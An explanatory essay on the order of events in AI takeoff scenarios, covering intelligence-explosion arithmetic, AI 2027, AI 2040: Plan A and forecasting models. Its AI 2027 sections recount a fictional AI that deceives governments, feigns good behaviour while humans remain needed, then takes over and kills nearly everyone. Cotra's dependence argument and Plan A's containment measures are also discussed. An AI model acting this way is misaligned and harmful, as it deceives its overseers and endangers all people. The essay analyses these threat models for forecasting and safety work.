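# The order of events in AI takeoff scenarios, and the steps they leave out

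## What does a takeoff scenario have to put in order?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. A takeoff scenario describes which abilities AI gains during that period, in what order and how quickly, and which technologies follow. Some scenarios stop at superintelligence, while others go on to capable robots, factories that build more factories, and nanotechnology, which here means molecule-sized machines that build products with atomic precision.

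AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI risk, warns that people have used the main terms for takeoff with overlapping and shifting meanings. A "hard" takeoff is sudden, and a "soft" one is gradual, meaning that progress has no jumps, though it can still become extremely fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has used "slow takeoff" for a path that ends in faster-than-exponential growth.

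### The intelligence explosion and its arithmetic

The idea behind most takeoff scenarios dates from the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

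Whether it would follow depends on how hard each improvement is to find. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put this into a simple relation in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving

Bostrom calls the two quantities "optimization power" and "recalcitrance". At first, nearly all the effort comes from people. Past a point Bostrom calls crossover, most of it comes from the AI itself, so improving the AI also increases the effort going into further improvements. Ordinary tools are nowhere near this point. They can speed up their own improvement, but far too little to matter. The guide gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the company's next improvement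 arrives about 1.0005 times as fast.

The bottom half of the fraction matters just as much. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote the relation as an equation. Let I be the system's intelligence, and let the effort be αI + β, where αI is what the system contributes to its own improvement and β is the help it gets from outside. If the difficulty is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

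and intelligence grows exponentially. But suppose the difficulty also rises in a straight line with intelligence, because the system finds the easy improvements first. The top and bottom of the fraction then grow together, the rate settles at a constant, and there is steady growth with no explosion. Benthall admits that this is not a decisive argument, since nobody has shown that difficulty does rise in this way. Bostrom also gives no units for intelligence, effort or difficulty. The relation is good for finding out where two people disagree, and it can't produce a date.

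A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. This doubling time, in years, is about 0.69 divided by the continuous yearly growth rate. If a country has one million robots and the number grows at a continuous rate of 69% a year, it doubles every year and reaches about a billion after ten doublings, or ten years. With a doubling time of one month, the same growth takes ten months. In Benthall's second case, where improvement keeps getting harder, each doubling eventually takes about twice as long as the one before.

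Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a moderate or fast takeoff likely, partly because a new human-level AI could read the whole internet or move onto far more hardware. In the discussion under the guide, one participant objected that developers would have used such easy gains long before their AI reached human level. That objection has held up well, since companies trained even their early language models on much of the internet. Most of the scenarios people now argue about run over months or years.

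### Two sequences

A scenario that goes beyond software has to combine two sequences of events, one cognitive and one physical.

The cognitive sequence runs from automated coding through automated AI research to superintelligence. The forecasting group AI Futures Project defines the steps in *AI Futures Model* (2025), a set of equations for predicting when each will arrive. An Automated Coder can do all of an AI company's coding and replace its entire coding staff. That makes experiments quicker to set up, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth running and what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher has the taste of the best human researcher and makes all the human researchers obsolete. A superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive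 tasks. In some simulations, the climb from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence takes a few months, while in others progress speeds up and then slows until more computing power arrives. A fast climb usually requires each doubling of ability to take less time than the last.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the physical sequence starts with AI systems designing robots and managing the people who build them. Capable robots come next, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see two main barriers to them: control, which depends largely on better AI, and cost, which tends to fall as production grows. Once robots can replace almost all skilled human labour, industry can extract its own materials, build its own factories and power plants, and make the chips for the AI that controls the robots. This self-expanding growth is the industrial explosion. In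 *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide the sequence into three phases: human labour under AI direction, then machines that reproduce themselves, then atomically precise manufacturing (nanotechnology).

Neither sequence can go far without the other. Robots need software that can control them. AI research needs chips and electricity, and often data that someone has to go out and collect. Benthall emphasizes this last dependence, arguing that a system can improve its own algorithms only up to a limit, after which it needs faster hardware and better data from its surroundings. A scenario therefore has to put the steps of both sequences in a single order. Three cognitive steps (coding, research, superintelligence) and four physical ones (directed workers, robots, self-expanding industry,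 nanotechnology) can be combined in 35 possible orders, even if each sequence keeps its own order.

### Why the order matters

The order of events determines how long AI keeps depending on people. In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra starts from the fact that removing all the humans from any major sector of the economy has always reduced its output to zero. Modern farms have far more machines than medieval ones, but those machines would sit idle without people. Cotra defines three thresholds for a sector. At adequacy, the machines can produce something on their own, however badly. At parity, losing the AIs would hurt the sector more than losing all the humans. At supremacy, output would rise if the humans left.

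Cotra applies these thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. She expects research to lead. If it does, for a period AI will outclass every human researcher but would still eventually stop working if people stopped maintaining the power plants and replacing the chips. That period ends when an AI population could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, as described in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra thought this plausible within five to ten years. The length of the period matters a great deal to anyone worried about AI taking power, because an AI that still needs human workers has a strong reason not to get rid of them.

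The order also affects how much warning there is. New mines, power plants and robot factories are hard to hide, so if they spread before superintelligence exists, governments and the public can watch it happen. If the cognitive sequence finishes first, the largest changes take place inside a few companies' data centres, and outsiders may know little until late. Speed makes this worse, because human brains and parliamentary calendars do not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of the last century running ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

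A takeoff scenario also has to specify who gains power first. Whoever has the best models and the most chips leads in AI research, but a lead in physical industry depends much more on factories, energy, raw materials and permission to build, and these may be in a different country. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. If superintelligence brings capable robots within months, the winner of the first race probably wins the second as well, but if the robots take a decade, someone else could still win it.

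### How a step goes missing

A scenario can skip a step in three ways. A furniture maker who plans to turn logs into chairs, for example, has to dry the timber first, or the chairs will warp.

- **Left out**: the plan goes straight from the sawmill to the workshop and never mentions drying. The step is still necessary, and the schedule is wrong.
- **Bypassed**: the maker switches to moulded plastic, so there is no timber to dry. This works if plastic chairs are good enough, and the maker has to show that they are.
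- **Compressed**: the maker buys a kiln, which dries boards in weeks where open air might take a year. The step remains, and the plan depends on the kiln being as fast as promised.

The same sorting works for takeoff. An author who moves from superintelligence to a world full of robots in one sentence has left out the factories. One who expects AI to go directly to nanotechnology is bypassing most of the robots, and one who describes robots building those factories in weeks is compressing construction. Each needs a different kind of evidence, and readers can easily mistake an omitted step for an argument that the step can be bypassed or compressed.

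Why a work leaves out steps depends partly on whether it is a model, a forecast or a scenario. A model is a set of equations, and its builders drop steps to keep it workable. The AI evaluation organisation METR did this openly in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which treats coding and research taste as a single skill. For that reason, METR offers the model as a prediction of when AI research becomes automated and does not estimate how long it then takes to reach superintelligence. AI Futures Project's 2025 model separates the two skills but omits automated hardware research, automated hardware production and automation of the wider economy, which make up almost the entire physical sequence.

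A forecast is the probability that something will happen by some date, and a forecaster can adjust it for what a model leaves out. With settings from Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project, the model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of an Automated Coder. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because the model omits hardware and economic automation. But this adjustment is a judgement and doesn't specify when each factory or robot would arrive.

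A scenario has to describe particular events. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland, who also co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives other people something specific to dispute, even if each detail is unlikely. Choosing the most likely event at every point can also leave out something that is more likely than not to happen eventually. Lifland gives the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A story built month by month would never include one, because in any given month it probably won't happen, yet the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%.

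Stories are also hard to revise. Lifland said that moving the takeoff by a year, or making it twice as fast, would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the authors made few such changes after their later calculations. The date in the title was close to the year they considered most likely. It was earlier than their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of AI matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028, and Lifland had a median of 2031. Several newspapers later compared the year in the story with a newer median and mistakenly reported the difference as a delay. AI Futures Project corrected this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

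## What order do detailed scenarios give, and where do they jump ahead?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, starting with the unreliable AI assistants of 2025. The group wrote the story one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises. Its two endings split in October 2027, when a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against them. The group wrote the "race" ending first, based on what seemed most plausible. In that ending, the committee votes six to four to continue, and human civilisation ends in 2030.

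### Superintelligence by the end of 2027

OpenBrain concentrates on automating AI research, because progress there speeds up everything that follows. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 has sped up the company's work on algorithms by 50%, so a week's work achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. In January 2027, Agent-2 makes that work three times as fast as it would be without AI. OpenBrain then runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman coder, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This raises the speed-up to only four times, because experiments need chips and extra coders don't create any. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that extra workers alone can't raise the speed-up beyond roughly 25 times, and that going further requires AI with better research taste than the best human researchers.

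By autumn, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing research at 60 times human speed, and in November they produce Agent-5. Each copy of Agent-5 is twice as far ahead of the best human genius in AI research as that genius is ahead of a typical OpenBrain scientist. It has no special training in most other fields, but it can learn them quickly from existing material. By mid-2028 it is far ahead of the top humans in every field, apart from a few niche skills that take practice.

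Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the rise in AI capabilities that takes up 2027 in their scenario could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

### A million robots a month

Agent-5 begins with great influence but very little machinery of its own. During 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building dangerous new weapons, while Chinese AIs tell the Chinese government the same about America. Both governments respond by creating special economic zones, where they waive regulations and let AI plan the factories. Investors supply trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move in for very high pay. Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of construction. Davidson and MacAskill put this phase, in which AI directs human labour, at the start of the physical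 sequence.

Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods or weapons, but most of it builds more factories. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million new robots a month. Their economy would double in about a year without outside trade, and trade with the human economy shortens that time. Mass production of robots therefore comes about 13 months after Agent-5 arrives, and about six months after mid-2028, when Agent-5 leads in every field.

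In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange for a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them, and the two governments take this for a peace deal. By the end of that year robots and factories have overcrowded the zones, so new zones open around the world. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled those and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 spreads into inhabited land for about three months, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

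The date of the takeover depends largely on how fast robots are produced. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could still switch it off and are still ahead in physical capabilities. It loses very little by waiting, since a delay of a few years barely changes how much of space it can eventually reach. So it behaves well for two and a half years while people build the machines that will make them unnecessary. This is the period of dependence on human workers that Cotra describes.

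### The case for building it in a year

Kokotajlo and colleagues include the conversion of factories to robot production but shorten the time it takes. Their main comparison is with the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. In the scenario, conversion goes about five times as fast, so a plant that took a year to convert in the 1940s would take ten weeks. They call this a reasonable but very uncertain guess for a million superintelligences managing the work.

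Robot factories also spread quickly in the other ending, in which OpenBrain slows down for a few months to rebuild its AI so that researchers can follow its reasoning. The notes to that ending give the fullest explanation of why this happens so fast. The AIs design the robots quickly because they have excellent simulations and need much less physical testing than human engineers would. Some of the testing they do need comes from the large robot fleets that companies such as Tesla have built by 2027. OpenBrain can easily buy the factories, because a fraction of a percent of its shares covers the price. While the factories are being converted, an AI can tell all the workers at once which part each should install and where, and track every supplier's deliveries.

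As evidence that good management can save this much time, Kokotajlo and colleagues cite Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who said that Elon Musk had built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They discounted this claim heavily, and wrote that they would otherwise have projected much faster growth. They were right to be careful, because a single project with a determined owner can get transformers, cranes and electricians ahead of others, but thousands of factories converting at once would have to compete with each other for them. The wartime comparison is also imperfect, because engineers in the 1940s already knew how to build planes and tanks, whereas the factories of 2028 have to switch to making robots that nobody has mass-produced before.

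To estimate the doubling time, Kokotajlo and colleagues compared a factory's weight with the weight of what it makes. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet of floor and produces 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. They had no figure for the plant's weight, so they used the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet. At the same weight per square foot, the Shanghai plant would weigh roughly 590,000 tons and produce its own weight in cars in under five months. A skyscraper probably weighs more per square foot than a low factory, so the real time may be shorter.

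The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the last stage of making a car. The Shanghai plant gets its steel, battery cells and chips from elsewhere. A self-reproducing robot economy must also reproduce the steel mills, mines, chip factories and power stations, so the comparison should include their weight with the factory's. Cars are also much simpler to make than the presses and machine tools that make them. The calculation makes a one-year doubling time seem less strange, but it doesn't establish that doubling would be that fast.

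At first, the robot economy can get around some of these missing industries by buying metal from human mines and stripping existing equipment for parts. By the time it outgrows these sources, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, millions of superintelligences will have found new deposits and invented new ways to work them, such as robots that mine the seabed. That may be right, but it requires many inventions in about a year.

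### Where the plot outruns its own figures

If robot production doubles once a year, the robots can't spread from the zones they occupy in 2028 to the oceans by 2030. Suppose production starts at a million a month at the end of 2028. With yearly doubling, there are about 25 million robots by early 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote that growth in the story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years, which would shorten a 20-year doubling time to between seven and eight months. Even if the whole speedup happened immediately, there would be only slightly more than 30 million robots by early 2030.

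If each robot had 1,000 square metres of factory floor and solar panels, thirty million robots would take up 30,000 square kilometres, which is about the area of Belgium and less than 0.01% of the ocean. To cover 1% of the ocean by early 2030, the robots would have to double every five or six weeks, starting in the first days of 2029.

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought such speeds might be possible eventually. They pointed out that some plants and insects double in weeks, and that superintelligent designers would have fewer constraints than evolution did. They also imagined a factory system that worked like algae, doubling twice a day until it covered the oceans. But such machines would be a new technology, close to proposed nanotechnology, and the story leaves out its development between the robots of 2028 and the crowded oceans of 2030.

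AI 2027 also leaves out chip factories. In 2029, Consensus-1 replaces the old models across both the US and China, running on hardware that the American and Chinese AIs designed together. The chapters on 2028 and 2029 don't mention where or how those chips are made, although a robot economy that can't make its own chips still depends on people to make them.

### Newman's objections

Steve Newman (2025), in *When Decades Become Days*, left the robots alone and asked what would have to be true for superintelligence to arrive on schedule. By the time it does, AI research in the story is moving 2,500 times as fast as it would without help from AI, or nearly seven years of progress every day. The comparison is with unassisted research at that same point, which may have slowed to a crawl once the easy discoveries are gone, so these aren't seven years at today's pace. It is still a colossal number.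 Newman showed how smaller gains could multiply up to it:

10 (better choice of experiments) × 5 (more learned from each) × 2 (no experiments lost to bugs) × 25 (less computing power per experiment) = 2,500

Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement, and the story needs all of them or something equally good.

Newman also doubted that the process would start so easily. The early speed-ups have to come from AI that people built without much help from AI. A tool that only writes code leaves much of a software engineer's job undone. If AI made every researcher five times as productive, progress would speed up less than fivefold, because the supply of chips and data would be the same.

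Another problem is that AI's abilities are uneven. AI beat the average radiologist at many image-analysis tasks years before it was ready to do a radiologist's job. Lifland answered that large coding projects demand judgement, such as noticing that an approach isn't working, and that an AI that learns this from code could use it elsewhere. Newman accepted that this could happen, but if the skill is specific to code, OpenBrain gets a superhuman programmer in 2027 and has to wait for AI's other abilities to catch up.

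Newman's best example of real-world feedback comes from the self-driving car company Waymo, which rented a car park next to two apartment buildings in San Francisco for its idle cars. As the cars crowded in during the middle of the night, they honked at one another. None of the developers had foreseen this, and they found out only because Waymo was running a lot of cars in a real city. *AI 2027* leaves no time for such discoveries. Its AIs have to become superhuman at biology with little help from biologists, and at business without running many businesses.

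This objection applies even more strongly to the half of the story that Newman didn't discuss. An AI can test a new training method in a data centre and know the result within days or weeks. A robot that works in a simulation still has to work in a hot factory with worn parts and badly labelled boxes, and a production line of robots can fail in ways that no single robot does. Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted that some physical testing is needed, but their schedule leaves very little time for it.

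Newman's last worry was that surprises usually delay complicated projects. Kokotajlo replied that this was just the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things take. The group's calculations include an allowance for unexpected delays, though Newman wasn't sure it was large enough.

### What has changed since 2025

The coding part of the story has held up best. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander credits *AI 2027*, which he helped write, with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. In a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that another controversial prediction seemed to be coming true. The length of coding tasks AI can complete on its own appeared to be growing faster than exponentially, although METR's test had become too easy to measure this well. So Newman's doubt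 about how the process would get started looks weaker than it did in 2025.

Kokotajlo partly addressed the need for real-world experience. Today's AI needs far more data than people do to learn a skill, and Kokotajlo considered this the strongest remaining possible barrier to progress. But it matters less in AI research, where AIs can generate huge amounts of data for themselves. That supports putting AI research early in the order. The same answer doesn't apply to factory work, where data comes from robots handling real objects.

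Kokotajlo's updated median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In the story this happens in autumn 2027, but that was a most likely date rather than a median. The order of events hasn't changed. Kokotajlo still expects AI companies to automate their own jobs before other people's, though he thinks it would be much better if they automated their own last.

### Superintelligence last

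In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario with nearly the opposite order. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040, and the physical economy grows enormously in the meantime. The group put the chance of something like this happening at between 5% and 20%.

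Alexander explains that the plan depends on controlling chips. In the late 2020s the two governments track down about 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. They then let AI improve step by step, at the same rate in both countries, and stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the top human geniuses. Guards, monitoring and restricted network connections can contain an AI at that level but not a superintelligence. Vast numbers of these AIs spend the next several years working out how to make a superintelligence safe.

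The group chose a delay of about a decade because they expect the agreement to weaken with time. Treaties collapse, and better technology makes secret projects easier. The missing 1.5% of chips could also be enough for a hidden intelligence explosion, though the group calculated that this would take more than ten years. The year 2040 is partly a storytelling choice. Alexander would let the pause run until 2100 if the AIs needed that long to be sure.

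Robot production grows before any of this happens. The countries in the agreement cap the growth of robot and computing production at a fourfold increase every year. A 2026 review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes the resulting figures. In 2032 the United States has a limit of 80 million robots, about one for every four Americans, and demand is so high that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. Building 80 million robots would take nearly seven years at the production rate that *AI 2027* reaches at the end of 2028. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans still have a paid job.

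American output grows by slightly more than 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, doubling about every 14 months. That is almost as fast as the economy that superintelligence builds in the zones in *AI 2027*, which would double in about a year on its own, even though governments in this scenario are deliberately holding growth back. AI Futures Project has world output rising roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year.

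Special economic zones free factories from regulation in *AI 2027*, whereas in *Plan A* they keep AI-driven industry in places where every country can watch it, partly because small differences in growth become dangerous so quickly. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started out equal, the American one would be nine times as large after ten years.

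| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Automated AI research, superintelligence, workers under AI direction, robots, self-expanding industry | US–China agreement, robots and fast industrial growth, AI at the level of top human geniuses, superintelligence |
| Superintelligence | November 2027 | 2040 |
| Mass robot production | A million a month by the end of 2028 | Enough for 80 million robots in the US by 2032 |
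| Time between the two | Robots about 13 months later | Robots at least 8 years earlier |
| Left out | Chip factories; the technology that fills the oceans by 2030 | What superintelligence goes on to build, which the group moved to an epilogue |
| Bypassed | Long real-world testing before superintelligence; new mines, at first | Superintelligence as the planner of industry |
| Compressed | Robot design, factory conversion and construction | Centuries of ordinary economic growth into about ten years |

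The most important entry in the table is the one about bypassing superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, factories go up so fast because superintelligence manages the work. In *Plan A*, tens of millions of robots are at work in 2032, a few years before AI reaches the level of the top human geniuses. If both scenarios are plausible, superintelligence makes the industrial explosion faster but isn't necessary for it, and enough roughly human-level AIs could direct one within several years. Kokotajlo's group therefore can't easily hold that superintelligence has to come before mass robot production. They believe it will come first if nobody intervenes, because AI companies are racing to automate their own research.

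The growth figures may be too high. The reviewer expected about 30% to 60% a year, a doubling time of 1.5 to 2.5 years, even with weaker restrictions than the plan calls for. That is still far faster than any large economy has ever grown for long. But the reviewer expected robots to spread sooner than in *Plan A*, and thought that without regulation a large shock to employment would probably come by about 2031. The reviewer also expected the robot cap to be the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate, because a limit based on population would reduce China's lead and the United States would object to one based on the number of robots each country already had.

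Putting industry first has a drawback that the usual order avoids. Every year of delay adds more chips, and the speed of AI research depends heavily on chips. Kokotajlo said in the interview with Rodriguez that if the agreement broke down and the race resumed, companies might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would have had at the start. The intelligence explosion would then be much faster than the one the governments had prevented. Tom Davidson has raised the same concern, and adds that the extra chips could even cause an explosion where a shortage would otherwise have ruled one out.

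The review questions whether a faster explosion would be more dangerous. It suggests that the risk depends more on how much people know about making AI safe when the explosion begins, and they would know more after several years of research. The plan addresses this danger by making the build-up reversible. Each country would hold a switch that could disable the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the centres would be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war.

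## Why do most models put AI research first?

Most people who model takeoff agree with Kokotajlo's group that, unless governments intervene, AI companies will automate their own research first.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the main reasons. AI researchers do their whole job on computers, so an AI doesn't need hands to replace them. The companies that want to automate the job also employ the people who do it, so they can study every step and generate the training data they need. Results come back quickly, and a company that speeds up its own research gets better AI before its rivals do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, adds that the work has many clear measures of success. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

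Chip design is also mostly computer work, but it lacks several of these advantages. Much of it depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. Engineers at firms such as the chip manufacturer TSMC pass it from master to apprentice, and AI companies can't easily train models on it. The tasks are also more varied than in software, and engineers have to test new processes on physical equipment. Chip manufacturing is even harder to automate, because it takes miners, drivers, builders and technicians as well as engineers, and robots have improved slowly.

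These reasons apply better to some parts of AI research than to others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which involves deciding what to try. Code can pass or fail a test within seconds, but a team may spend six months on a research direction and still not know, long afterward, whether it was worth the time. So the case for early automation is strong for coding and weaker for research taste.

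### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three ways AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, which existing factories produce. In the chip production loop, robots build more chip factories. Each loop has a delay between the work and the better AI that results, which then does the next round of work.

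| Loop | What AI has to automate | Delay in each round | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | About 3 months to train a leading model, less for fine-tuning | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, manufacturers and equipment makers | Many months to adapt factories and print a stock of new chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
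| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories, including mining | Years to build a new factory | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The delay in making new chips favours software even if the other reasons don't hold. If AI became able to do chip research and AI research on the same day, it could still improve its software several times before the first new chips arrived, so most of the early progress would come from software.

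The software loop is the fastest, but it is also the least likely to accelerate. If the number of robots doubles, they can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots themselves makes growth faster still. But twice as many researchers may find fewer than twice as many good ideas. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at about 90% for all three loops. It calls these estimates very rough, and they don't account for regulation or conflict.

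AI research could therefore come first without leading directly to superintelligence. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improvements increase effective computing power about a thousandfold and then slow down. The next acceleration comes from chip technology or from all three loops.

### From coder to superintelligence in the *AI 2027* forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, published the calculations behind the cognitive half of *AI 2027*. They assumed that training runs stop getting larger, so that all the progress has to come from software. This would be a software intelligence explosion, one driven by better algorithms and training on a roughly fixed stock of chips. They defined four milestones:

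- **Superhuman coder**: AI does the coding of the company's best coder 30 times as fast. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers.
- **Superhuman AI researcher**: AI does the best researcher's whole job, including the choice of experiments, at the same speed and in the same numbers.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher**: AI is ahead of the best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the company's median researcher.
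- **Superintelligence**: AI has a lead of this kind at every cognitive task, measured against the whole of each profession.

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would take to cross it without AI's help. They then estimated how many times faster software research would go once AI reaches each milestone.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
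|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 15% chance of no time at all, otherwise about 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | | April 2028 |

Here is how the calculation works for one gap, with invented numbers. Suppose people would need 12 years to cross it. AI makes research 10 times as fast at the start of the gap and 40 times as fast at the end, passing 20 in the middle. Divide the work into three parts of four human years each:

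- 4 years at 10 times the speed take 4.8 months.
- 4 years at 20 times the speed take 2.4 months.
- 4 years at 40 times the speed take 1.2 months.

The 12 years shrink to 8.4 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the speed-up rise smoothly instead of in three jumps, and they ran the calculation many times with different guesses. In their median results, the 19-year gap takes less than four months and the 95-year gap takes about two months. The 95-year gap has the most work but takes the least time because the speed-up grows faster than the amount of work.

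Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the figure of 19 years by extrapolating from two guesses. They guessed that an AI as good as the company's median researcher would represent about ten years of research at the 2025 pace, and that matching the best researcher would take people five more years. That raises the total from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next milestone is twice as far away, so they applied the factor twice. 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 34 years, which is 19 more than 15. If the five years were ten, the factor would be 2 and the gap would be 60 years. Their 80% range for this gap runs from 2.3 years to 380.

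The speed-ups are guesses too. A superhuman coder might write code 100 times as fast as people do, but experiments would take just as long to run, so most of the benefit would come from using chips better. The company could give all its chips to the most urgent project for a while, run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they spoil a result and test several things at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed the size of each gain, multiplied the guesses to get a 5.8-fold speed-up, and lowered that to 5.

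When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the same method to the superhuman researcher, it gave a speed-up of 417. They thought this was too high and turned to surveys instead. In one, an informal poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. In another, eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if all their colleagues were as good as the best. Two calculations based on surveys like these gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. Both calculations used the survey of eight, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that if the original method overestimates the speed-up so much for the researcher, it may also overestimate it for the coder.

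They also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch for estimates. The forecasters' combined median for the gap between the superhuman researcher and the superintelligent one was a year, about three times as long.

A common objection is that the slowest task limits everything else. If collecting data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that AI can also reduce the amount of work needed. An AI that ran experiments no faster than people, but chose ones that were three times as valuable, would triple the rate of progress. They are right, but their forecast therefore depends heavily on research taste, the hardest skill to train. They see a 30% chance that going from AI coder to AI researcher is a scientific problem that better engineering can't solve, partly because research is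 much harder to grade than code.

### What the newer model changed

In December 2025, a single model from AI Futures Project replaced both this forecast and a companion forecast of when coding would become automated. The older coding forecast treated human and AI labour as the only input to software research. The new model adds computing power for experiments and lets the company's supply of chips grow during the takeoff.

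It also corrects two mistakes. The old forecast implicitly assumed that doubling research effort would double the rate of progress forever, as if ideas never became harder to find. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help before reaching the superhuman coder stage. With Lifland's median settings, these and other changes moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. Most of that delay came from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI.

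The takeoff is also slower in the new model than in the old forecast. Once AI does all the coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less, because the company runs short of chips for experiments. The pace then depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the old forecast, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last.

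The uncertainty is large. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old forecast. A growing chip supply makes the takeoff faster than better research taste alone would. Lifland put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year of the Automated Coder at 30%.

The AI Futures Project still puts AI research first. But in its median case, an explosion driven by research taste alone no longer sustains itself, so the speed of the takeoff depends more on chip production.

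### When does software progress accelerate?

Chan and colleagues state the condition with an equation from the economics of innovation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

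- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At lower values, they duplicate some of one another's work.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.
- ***c*** is a constant that sets the starting speed.

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Researchers usually express this as *r* = λ/β, and growth accelerates when *r* is above 1. The equation is a measurable version of Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty.

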